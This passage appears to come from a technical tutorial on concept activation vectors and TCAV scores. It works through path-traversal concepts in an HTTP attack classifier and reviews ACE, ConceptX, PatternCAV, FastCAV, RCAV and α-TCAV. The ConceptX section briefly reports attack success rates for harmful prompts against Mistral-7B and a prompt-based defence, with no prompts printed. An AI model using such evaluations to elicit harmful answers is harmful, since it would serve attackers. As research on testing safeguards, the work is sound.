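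The procedure of Rejimol Robinson and colleagues is open to this objection. Their results were consistent, but a circular test would also give consistent results.

The test still provides some information, because a SHAP value measures the effect of a string's presence in the input, while a CAV is a single direction in one layer. Several strings can each raise a score without sharing a direction, so a concept that merges them could fail the test. If the examples are sound, the analyst would therefore learn more from a failure than from a success.

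One remedy is to compute attributions on one part of the data and take the examples and test requests from another. This guards against concepts built on chance patterns in a few requests, but it does little about the circularity, since the same classifier will generally rely on the same strings in new requests. Holding out spellings is a stricter test. If the direction comes only from requests with a literal "../", the linear classifier behind it should also place requests with "%2e%2e/" on the concept side. If it places them with the counterexamples, the direction represents specific characters, and the name "path traversal" is wrong.

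Matched counterexamples provide a stronger test. Replacing the path with "report.pdf" rules out the possibility that the direction merely represents attacks in general, but the sets still differ in the strings that SHAP selected. A stricter contrast includes "../" in both sets, but only the concept examples leave the permitted folder. The presence of "../" then can't separate the sets, so a positive result would be evidence for the wider idea of escaping the folder. This answers most of the objection, though the analyst must also balance file names and path lengths, or the classifier may separate the sets by those.

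Experts can also propose concepts without seeing the attributions. Some should be plausible causes of the label and others should be irrelevant. Marmello tested a concept for IP addresses, which could serve as an irrelevant control if addresses are equally common in every class. If this control scores as high as path traversal, the test fails to separate relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. Controls give a baseline for the scores of attribution-based concepts, but those concepts were selected for their effect on the classifier, so they are still more likely to score high. A high score for an independently proposed concept is therefore better evidence. However, experts may never think of a shortcut such as "filename".

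### ACE: clustering pieces of the input

Ghorbani and colleagues also warn that people may fail to pick the right concepts to test. Their method, ACE (automated concept-based explanations), extracts candidate concepts from the inputs of a class. They applied it to the image classifier Inception-V3, using 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

For each class, ACE takes 50 images and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse cut captures whole objects, and the finer ones capture parts and textures. ACE enlarges each of the 7,250 segments to the model's input size, fills the space around it with grey, and records its activation in a late layer. It then clusters the activations into 25 groups and keeps the 40 segments nearest the centre of each. As a frequency check, it discards groups that come from only a few images. ACE uses the remaining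 groups as concept examples and ranks them by TCAV score.

Thirty people tested whether the groups made sense. Given six images, they had to find the one that didn't belong. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. When they described a group in one word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. The groups were coherent, but people agreed much less on what to call them. As Lee and colleagues note, ACE supplies no labels, so a person still has to inspect each cluster and name it at the end of the procedure.

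The number of concepts is also a choice. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, forms 10 clusters by default, but users can change this. Too many clusters can split one idea into several concepts. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents them differently. Literal and encoded path traversals might split in the same way.

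The circularity objection applies to ACE because it takes segments from the class under study and groups them by the network's own activations. In a separate experiment that gives better evidence, removing the five most important concepts from 1,000 new images caused errors on more than 80% of those the network had classified correctly. Ghorbani and colleagues also pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the expected class. The concepts evidently matter to the network even without the arrangement that lets a person recognise the object.

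Ghorbani and colleagues left text to future work because images are easier to divide into meaningful units. An HTTP request has natural segments, such as parameter values and headers, but no obvious equivalent of the grey border used to pad image segments. An analyst could instead take the activations of a segment's tokens with the rest of the request in place. These activations would also reflect the surrounding text, so requests from the same site might cluster for reasons unrelated to the attack.

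### ConceptX: Shapley values for meaningful words

ConceptX, the method in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025), explains the answers of large language models without the grouping or the example sets. It keeps the content words of a prompt, such as nouns and verbs, and ignores words such as "the" and "is". It looks up each content word in ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge, and treats words with many connections as rich in meaning. Each word it keeps counts as a "concept". In the terms used here, ConceptX is a feature attribution method with carefully chosen features, and it does not test for an idea inside the network.

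ConceptX samples many subsets of these words. It either deletes the words missing from a subset or replaces them with neutral words or antonyms to keep the sentence grammatical. The model answers each altered prompt, and a second model turns the answer into a vector. ConceptX then measures the cosine similarity between this vector and the vector of a target, such as the original answer or the word "harmful". A word's importance is the average similarity when it is present minus the average when it is absent, so averages of 0.80 and 0.55 give an importance of 0.25.

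In one evaluation, 240 prompts included "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and invited stereotyped advice. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over 50% of cases, while TokenSHAP, a Shapley-based method that scores all tokens, did so in under 10%. Part of the gap arises because ConceptX ranks only content words. "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO" has about four, so a random ranking would put "woman" in the top two half the time, though the chance is lower for longer prompts. TokenSHAP's result is still poor, since a random ranking of all eight words would put "woman" in the top two 25% of the time.

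Two further experiments removed the word that each method ranked highest. The first used 1,113 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from Mistral-7B and measured the share that succeeded. The second used sentences from film reviews and measured how much the removal changed a sentiment score.

| Method that chose the word | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Sentiment change, Gemma-3-4B | Sentiment change, Mistral-7B |
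|---|---|---|---|
| No word removed | 0.463 | – | – |
| Random choice | 0.383 | 0.132 | 0.133 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.312 | 0.333 | 0.236 |
| ConceptX, deleting absent words | 0.242 | 0.281 | 0.247 |
| ConceptX, neutral replacements | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to name the word | 0.233 | 0.417 | 0.417 |

ConceptX clearly beat TokenSHAP on harmful prompts, but asking GPT-4o mini to pick the responsible word worked slightly better. Self-Reminder, a defence that surrounds the prompt with reminders to answer responsibly, also did slightly better than ConceptX, with an attack success rate of 0.223. Removing a word such as "drug" can turn a harmful question into a harmless one, so ConceptX's lower attack success rate doesn't by itself show that it identified what the model was responding to.

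The sentiment results are mixed, with TokenSHAP ahead on Gemma. Amara and colleagues attribute that lead to Gemma's reliance on words such as "not" and "no", which ConceptX leaves out. But a separate RoBERTa classifier supplied the sentiment scores, so the experiment shows which words mattered to that classifier and doesn't establish that they influenced Gemma.

Dropping function words halves the computing time, although it still grows exponentially with the number of content words. The filter would work badly on HTTP requests because "../", which moves up a folder, is neither a noun nor a verb. ConceptX would discard it and might keep only "passwd". A version for HTTP could score whole parameter values instead, but it would still treat "../../etc/passwd" and its encoded form as separate values, and an analyst would have to identify them as the same attack.

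## Computing a concept activation vector and its TCAV score

Once the analyst has examples and counterexamples of path traversal, they can test whether the Dir-Traversal logit responds to the difference between the two sets. Kim and colleagues' method for this uses a linear classifier, a gradient and a count.

### From examples to a direction

The analyst has to choose a layer. In image networks, Kim and colleagues could recognise colours from activations at any depth, but they recognised people and objects more accurately in higher layers. This suggests testing an abstract concept such as path traversal in the middle or upper layers, though text models may behave differently.

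If only a linear step separates a layer's activation a from the logit, the logit is w·a + b, and its gradient with respect to a is w for every input. Every request in the class then has the same sensitivity to the concept, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports that scores moved towards these extremes at later layers, and recommends testing several layers.

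Next, the analyst runs the network on every example and records the activation at the chosen layer, such as the [CLS] vector.

A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that an activation has only two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and that training produces this rule for recognising path traversal:

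`3a₁ + 4a₂ > 19.5`

The boundary is the line on which the sum equals 19.5. The sum increases fastest in the direction (3, 4), which is perpendicular to this line and is called the normal to the boundary. The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

Before using the CAV, the analyst should check the classifier's accuracy on examples left out of training. Kim and colleagues kept a test set one third the size of the training set. Accuracy on the training examples is almost useless because a linear rule can nearly always perfectly separate 100 activations of 768 numbers each, even with randomly assigned labels. If accuracy on the unseen examples is close to chance, the direction doesn't represent the concept, and a score computed from it would mean little.

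An analyst can also check a CAV by sorting other inputs by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. An analyst could similarly read the 20 highest-ranked requests to see whether they are traversals or merely long.

### From a direction to a score

Conceptual sensitivity is the rate at which the class's logit changes as the activation moves along the CAV:

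`S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + ε·v) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v`

Here x is the input, f(x) is its activation at the chosen layer, v is the CAV, and h stands for the remaining layers up to the class logit. The second form takes little compute. The gradient ∇h comes from the network, and the dot product multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adds the results.

The TCAV score is a proportion:

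`TCAV score = number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0 / number of inputs in the class`

The next table applies both formulas to five invented Dir-Traversal requests and the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Request | Gradient of the logit | Calculation | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.6 × 0 − 0.8 × 1 | −0.8 | No |
| C | (2, −1) | 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 | 0.4 | Yes |
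| D | (−1, 0.7) | −0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 | −0.04 | No |
| E | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A small step towards path traversal would raise the Dir-Traversal logit for 60% of these requests.

The gradient describes what would happen if the activation moved, and it can be positive for a request that contains no path traversal. The classifier might also have given all five requests the same label without using the concept. The score therefore does not show that path traversal caused 60% of the decisions.

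The score of 0.6 also does not measure the size of the effect. It would be the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. Request D counts as much as any other negative response although its sensitivity is almost zero, and changing its gradient from (−1, 0.7) to (−1, 0.8) would raise the score to 0.8. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could include the magnitudes. The average sensitivity here is 0.172, and reporting it beside the score would show that the strong negative response of request B largely offsets the positive ones.

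A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous. The concept may have little or no effect on the class's logit, or it may strongly raise the logit for half the requests and strongly lower it for the other half. A higher logit doesn't always mean a higher probability. If a step in the concept's direction raises the Dir-Traversal logit by 0.2 and the Remote-file-Inclusion logit by 0.5, Dir-Traversal becomes less probable relative to Remote-file-Inclusion, despite its positive sensitivity.

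Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. Kim and colleagues define the score over all inputs with the class label, while *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) defines it over inputs that contain the concept.

### Repeating the test against random sets

The CAV depends on which counterexamples the analyst happens to draw. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N as the number of random examples N grows, so small sets give unstable directions. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the concept examples fixed and train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set. This gives 500 TCAV scores, and a two-sided t-test asks whether their mean differs from 0.5:

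`t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)`

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. If 500 runs have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.20, t is about 3.4, which is clearly significant. With the same mean and standard deviation but only 20 runs, t is about 0.7. Enough runs can therefore make a mean score barely above 0.5 significant, so it is still worth checking the mean itself.

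Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They have two hypotheses, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. An analyst who tests ten concepts in four layers has 40 hypotheses and would need a threshold of 0.00125.

In one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra", but the t-test rejected its CAV. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept. This is encouraging, though that judgment depends on the expectation that a zebra classifier should use stripes.

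Another version of the test compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained with random inputs in place of the concept examples. This comparison is more informative because random directions often score far from 0.5. If all the requests in a class have similar gradients, almost any direction either raises the logit for nearly all of them or lowers it for nearly all. A concept score of 0.95 is therefore much weaker evidence if a third of random CAVs also reach it.

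The random CAVs should come from many different "concept" sets. Any fixed set of 50 inputs differs from the average input in some accidental way, and reusing the set repeats that difference in every run. The scores will then be consistent, and a t-test can accept the set as a concept even though it has no meaning.

### The experiments that made the case for concepts

Kim and colleagues had to show that the TCAV score tracks what a network uses, which is normally unknown, so they built a dataset in which they could estimate it. The dataset had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each picture had a caption written into it. In one version, the caption always named the correct class. In others, a random word replaced the correct caption with some probability, up to 100%.

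They trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise, and then tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions should fail. For the concept test, they made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions, shuffling the remaining pixels so that only the text was recognisable.

The scores closely matched the accuracy results. When classifying cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture concept scored higher in each. For cucumbers, reliance varied between networks. As captions became less reliable, both accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose. This is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two competing cues, but these cues were easy to separate and define. A caption has a fixed place in the picture and nothing in common with a cucumber, whereas "../"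 and the idea of leaving a folder are closely linked.

The same networks were used to test saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as an image with the important pixels highlighted, on fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person worked with one of two networks, trained with either no caption noise or 100% noise, and completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two attribution methods. In each task, they saw four pictures with their saliency maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on ten-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a five-point scale.

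The maps conveyed which cue was more important only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong cue. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one attribution method conveyed the correct answer, the other did not.

This result was a major argument for concepts over attributions, but the comparison was uneven. People had to judge importance by eye from the maps, while TCAV gave a number for each cue that no participant had to interpret. A fairer comparison would have added up the attributions over the caption and over the rest of the picture, then compared the totals. The experiment shows that people read saliency maps badly, but not whether the attributions themselves contained the right answer. It also did not cover SHAP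 or text.

A medical experiment tested whether an expert could learn from TCAV scores. The network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (absent) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also scored fairly high. The network did often misclassify grade 1 as grade 2, and the consulting doctor said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight. A security engineer could use TCAV in the same way if a concept that belongs to one attack class scored high for another.

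Kim and colleagues also tested the method on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. They made the network classify noise and unrelated pictures as zebras almost every time, but the pattern of concept scores differed from that of real zebras. They suggest that an unusual pattern could help flag such inputs, but concede that this may not be enough for a defence. An attacker who knew about this check could presumably try to produce the usual scores as well as the wrong classification.

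### Finding the direction without a classifier

A linear classifier finds weights that separate two sets, and the best such weights may not point in the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose path traversal raises the first of two numbers in an activation by 1 and doesn't affect the second, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that both numbers rise and fall with the length of the request. Subtracting the second number from the first cancels most of the variation due to length, so a classifier separates the sets better with a negative weight on the second number.

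Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated variation a distractor and derive how far it turns the weights away from the true direction. If the shared variation has a variance of 1 and each number also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), which is about 40 degrees off. For a request whose gradient is (0.2, 1), the sensitivity is 0.2 along the true direction but 0.2 − 0.83 = −0.63 along the classifier's weights. If every request in the class has a similar gradient, the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

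Their alternative, PatternCAV, reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activation, it predicts each number in the activation from the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, the result is simply the difference of two means:

`v = mean activation of concept examples − mean activation of counterexamples`

If the means are (4, 5) and (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), which gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8) again. In the length example, if both sets contain the same mix of long and short requests, length averages out and the result is (1, 0). If the traversal examples are longer on average, the difference of means includes length too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the same point about correlated concepts, where the vector points towards a mixture of them. PatternCAV therefore still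 needs matched counterexamples.

Pahde and colleagues tested PatternCAV on artificial bird pictures. Each of ten classes had one defining body part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random, so a network could classify the birds correctly only by using the defining part. For two of three network designs, PatternCAV gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifier-based CAVs gave scores closer to 0.5. For the third design, every method did equally well. They measured each score's distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 counted as much as a score of 1. The result is therefore stronger evidence about detecting dependence than about getting its direction right.

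FastCAV, the faster method from Schmalwasser and colleagues, takes the mean activation of the concept examples and subtracts the mean of all examples, including the counterexamples. With n concept examples and m counterexamples, this equals m/(n + m) times the difference of means. *Concept activation vectors* shows that FastCAV therefore points in the same direction as PatternCAV and gives the same TCAV scores. It also shows that the direction from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, approaches this same direction as the penalty grows. The analyst therefore has two basic options, the weights of a classifier or the difference of means, and can use ridge regression to move between them.

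Schmalwasser and colleagues compared FastCAV with a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that researchers most often use for CAVs. FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster, and up to 63.6 times. The table gives their results for four image networks in the last layer before the prediction. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

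| Network | Numbers per activation | Seconds per CAV, FastCAV | Seconds per CAV, SVM | Similarity across random sets, FastCAV | Similarity across random sets, SVM | Similarity of FastCAV to SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 100,352 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | 151,296 | 1.0 | 50.5 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 1,049,600 | 6.1 | 252.2 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
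| RegNetY | 1,064,448 | 6.1 | 312.4 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors averaged 0.81 to 0.90 over all the layers tested, which corresponds to angles of roughly 26 to 36 degrees. These angles are small for spaces with so many dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. On GoogLeNet, both methods gave similar conclusions about which concepts mattered, and the TCAV scores usually varied less with FastCAV.

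FastCAV is stable across runs because the mean of the concept examples stays fixed and only the mean of the random examples changes. The SVM instead relearns its weights in each run, using a partly random procedure. However, badly chosen concept examples would produce an equally stable CAV for the wrong concept.

In theory, the two methods agree if, among other conditions, the activations in each set vary equally in all directions. The request-length example breaks this condition. Accuracy on new examples differed by more than 25 percentage points for only 2.8% of the CAVs, and each method was sometimes the more accurate one. In one layer of ViT-B/16, the SVM recognised a concept with 95% accuracy and FastCAV with 55%, little better than chance. An analyst who uses the difference of means should therefore check its accuracy as well.

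Speed matters less for [CLS] vectors, which are much smaller. In a test on a smaller network for chest X-rays, fitting an SVM took 0.44 seconds per CAV, so 500 runs would take under four minutes. For text classifiers, the choice of method should depend mainly on the purpose. Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for measuring sensitivity, which requires the right direction, and say a classifier may be better for detecting whether an input contains the concept.

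### Taking a finite step

The gradient is only a local slope, so request D, with a sensitivity of −0.04, could still gain from a larger move towards path traversal if the slope turned positive a short way along. Pfau and colleagues therefore move the activation by a fixed distance and run the rest of the network again. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), measures

`s(x) = p(f(x) + α·v) − p(f(x))`

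where p is the softmax probability of the class and α is the length of the step, 10 in their main experiments. Using the probability also takes the other classes' logits into account. The class-wide score is still the share of inputs with a positive result (strictly, one that isn't negative), minus 0.5 so that zero marks the neutral point.

To test RCAV on single images, Pfau and colleagues trained a network on pictures of lymph node tissue after raising the contrast of the cancerous samples, so that contrast became a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how the prediction changed, which gave them the true sensitivity. RCAV ranked 92% of image pairs correctly by sensitivity, compared with 45% for the gradient. On pictures of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were 64% and 53%.

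The 45% is the gradient's worst result, but in three other layers it ordered 68% to 70% of pairs correctly, still behind RCAV's 83% to 91%. The longer step probably doesn't explain the difference. RCAV ordered 81% of pairs correctly with a step of 0.1, and for steps up to a length of 10, its average effect grew in proportion to the step, as it would if the response were nearly linear. The switch from logits to probabilities may have contributed more.

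Pfau and colleagues also replaced the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the examples' labels, train a CAV on the shuffled data, compute its score, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these CAVs that score at least as far from the neutral point as the real one. If 40 of 500 do, p is 0.08, and the concept's score is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The controls were pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated: colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test found a significant effect every time, while RCAV with the permutation test found none after correction for multiple tests. To separate the effect of changing the method from that of changing the test, the next table gives the share of significant results for each combination, using the shark class before that correction.

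| Significance test | RCAV's finite step | TCAV's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with uniformly random directions | 40% | 80% |
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |

Changing the test helped more than changing the score, though the best result needed both. These rates assume that the network ignores texture when it recognises a shark. Nobody has verified this, so some of the "false" positives may be real. Even so, a t-test that accepts every control is of little use. The permutation test works with any way of computing the CAV, and several hundred shuffles take only minutes for [CLS] vectors.

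## Deciding whether a TCAV score can be trusted

A TCAV score can pass a permutation test and still be misleading. It may change when the analyst draws new counterexamples, or it may reflect something other than the named concept. These failures have different causes and need separate checks.

### Scores that change from run to run

Suppose new counterexamples rotate the CAV from the earlier example by about 7 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.866), while the five invented Dir-Traversal requests and their gradients stay the same.

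| Request | Sensitivity with the first CAV | Sensitivity with the second CAV |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | −0.80 | −0.87 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| D | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TCAV score | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Request D's sensitivity changes sign, which raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8. But the mean sensitivity falls by about a third, mostly because of request C. An analyst who looked only at the score would conclude that path traversal matters more than in the first run.

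Training a CAV on more random counterexamples makes it steadier, but often doesn't steady the TCAV score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* varied the number of random examples from 10 to 300 and trained 50 CAVs at each size, each on a fresh draw. It tested images, a table of personal incomes, film reviews, and models that combine images with text. For one of the two text models, a sentiment classifier, hand-picked sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives defined the concepts. In all four kinds of data, ten times as many examples cut the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) to about a tenth, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings.

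The study attributes this mainly to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is close to zero. For example, a request might have a true sensitivity of 0.02, the value that unlimited counterexamples would give. If estimates from 50 counterexamples have a standard deviation of 0.2 around that value, about 54% of runs would count the request as positive. With 5,000 counterexamples, the standard deviation falls to 0.02, and 84% of runs would do so. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative at any sample size.

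Averaging over a large class doesn't necessarily make the TCAV score stable, because all the sensitivities in one run depend on the same CAV. If 20 of 100 requests come from one scanning tool and have nearly identical gradients, their sensitivities may all change sign together between runs and move the score by 0.2. Attack data may be especially prone to this, since automated tools send many near-copies of the same request.

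The simplest check is to report the spread of scores across the repeated runs along with their mean. It also helps to record how often each request is positive. If a request is positive in 55 of 100 runs, its result is unclear, and if a class has many such requests, its score is imprecise. For a steadier mean, the study recommends many runs with a modest number of examples each. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of 25 independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.04.

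### Replacing the yes-or-no count

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes the score itself. The ordinary score counts an input as 1 if its sensitivity S(x) is positive and as 0 otherwise. α-TCAV counts it as Φ(α × S(x)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Φ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, so an input with almost no sensitivity counts as about 0.5. The parameter α sets the steepness of this rise. As α grows, the result approaches the ordinary score, and as α approaches zero, the value for every input approaches 0.5.

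A single α doesn't suit a whole class, because the sensitivity of some inputs is much noisier than that of others. The class-wide version therefore divides each sensitivity by its own standard deviation τ(x) before averaging over the class:

`score = average of Φ( κ × S(x) / τ(x) )`

If the CAV is a difference of means, τ(x) follows from the examples without any repeated runs:

`τ(x)² = V₁ / n + V₂ / m`

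Here n and m are the numbers of concept examples and counterexamples. V₁ is the variance, across the concept examples, of the dot product of the gradient for x with each example's activation. V₂ is the same variance across the counterexamples.

Schnoor and colleagues propose two values for κ, which controls the steepness. With κ = 1, each input contributes the estimated probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation about the sensitivity. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s ordinary scores, each from a CAV trained on a separate share of the examples.

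In the example with five requests, suppose each of the two numbers in the CAV has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. With κ = 1, switching from the first CAV to the second raises request D's contribution from 0.37 to 0.81 and lowers request C's from 0.96 to 0.73. The other three hardly change. The smoothed score rises from 0.67 to 0.71, while the ordinary score rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

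In theory, the version with κ = 1/√(s − 1) has about a third less variance than the matching average of ordinary scores when a concept is neutral. Schnoor and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, not on text, using ten attributes, ten bird classes, and between 40 and 400 examples per CAV. Over 250 redraws of the examples, it had the lowest variance of the four methods they compared, and the ordinary score had the highest. But the ranking of concepts barely changed, so the main gain is a more reproducible score and a better account of its uncertainty.

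Schnoor and colleagues also compared the scores with two reference directions. One contrasted all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it, so it partly reflected which species tend to have the attribute. The other made this contrast within each species and then averaged across species. The two references could give quite different results for the same attribute and class, and smoothing did not remove the difference. Likewise, if most traversal examples come from one scanning tool, a smoothed score would be stable but would estimate the combined effect of traversal and the tool.

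The two studies disagree about how to use a fixed supply of examples. The variability study recommends dividing them among several CAVs, whereas Schnoor and colleagues recommend using them all to train one, because smaller sets push the expected score towards 0.5. For instance, if a CAV trained on all the examples would count a request as positive 98% of the time, splitting the examples into five sets would lower this to about 81%. For the ordinary score, splitting and averaging is still a sensible way to reduce the variance. With a difference-of-means CAV, smoothing seems the better choice because τ(x) is easy to compute.

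The formula for τ(x) also shows that the usual procedure, which repeats the test with new counterexamples only, can miss most of the uncertainty. With 50 concept examples, 5,000 counterexamples and equal variances in both sets, 99% of the uncertainty comes from the concept examples, and even hundreds of runs that reuse the same 50 will not reveal that part. An analyst should also redraw the concept examples, for instance by computing CAVs from random halves of the set.

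### Layers that disagree

An analyst who tests the path traversal concept in two layers of the HTTP classifier may get a high score in one and a low score in the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found such contradictions in image networks. They created Elements, a dataset of artificial pictures that each contain four shapes of varying colour and texture. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" seemed to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The linear classifiers recognised shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both layers, so a failure to detect the concept doesn't explain the contradiction.

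Non-linear operations between layers can prevent a CAV in one layer from having an equivalent in the next. Many networks, for example, replace negative activations with zero. Adding 0.5 to an activation of 2 then raises the next layer's input by 0.5, but adding 0.5 to an activation of −1 has no effect, because both −1 and −0.5 become zero. The same change in one layer therefore has different effects on different inputs, and no single direction in the next layer can reproduce them all. Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two layers can be equivalent for every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. They think real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

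They suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, though they call this speculation. If they are right, one layer of the HTTP classifier might respond to runs of dots and slashes and a later one to an attempt to leave the folder. The two layers' TCAV scores would then measure different things, even though they share a concept name.

The check is to test several layers and measure how far they agree:

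`consistency = |2p − 1|`

Here p is the share of layers in which the concept's score is above the average score of random CAVs. The result is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, so layers usually agreed. But 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which is too many for an analyst to rely on one layer.

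Disagreement between layers is a result and belongs in the write-up. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a type of skin cancer, and tested whether a ruler in the photograph affected the diagnosis. One layer suggested that the ruler made a malignant verdict more likely, and another suggested the opposite. The accuracy of the two sets of CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, which gave no reason to prefer either answer, so they treated the result as inconclusive. Testing every layer takes little computation for a text classifier with one [CLS] vector in each of twelve layers.

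### Directions that mix several concepts

A high TCAV score for a concept may instead reflect another concept that usually occurs with it. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and demonstrated it with three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version, showed a small one in the second, and was close to the similarity between two CAVs for the same concept in the third.

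The effect on the scores was already visible in the second version of the dataset, where "red" also scored high for "striped triangles", even though that label depends only on texture and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use colour. This inference is reasonable but not proven, because every red shape in this version is a triangle, and the network could have treated red as extra evidence for the class without needing it.

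A CAV can also represent the absence of other concepts. Mutually exclusive concepts often had CAVs with negative similarity, so the CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green". Similarly, a CAV for path traversal may partly represent "not code injection" if the classifier has learned to treat the two as alternatives.

The recommended check is to compute CAVs for related concepts and see whether their similarities match an expert's expectations. The CAV for path traversal should be closer to the one for "reads a system file" than to those for "long request" or "comes from a particular browser". If it is just as close to an irrelevant concept, the analyst should collect examples that separate the two, such as short traversals and long harmless requests, and repeat the test.

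Doctors diagnosing melanoma look for features such as blood vessels, which may be regular, irregular or absent. With random photographs as counterexamples, the linear classifiers for these medical concepts in the melanoma network reached only 50–65% accuracy. With photographs in which the feature was absent, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but comparing the concepts showed that those with opposite meanings had often become the most similar to each other. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity only with "irregular vascular structures".

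Nicolson and colleagues think the shared counterexamples caused this, and a small example shows how they could. Suppose the average activation is (1, 5) for regular vessels, (−1, 5) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for photographs without visible vessels. Subtracting the average for the photographs without vessels from each of the other two gives (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which have a cosine similarity of 24/26, or about 0.92. Both vectors mainly represent the presence of vessels. An analyst could find the contrast between regular and irregular vessels, (2, 0), by using one set as the counterexamples for the other.

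Many of the scores for these medical concepts were consistent across layers and agreed with medical knowledge, since irregular features scored high for malignant cases. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful scores. An analyst who checked only consistency and plausibility would probably have accepted the scores.

### Concepts tied to a position

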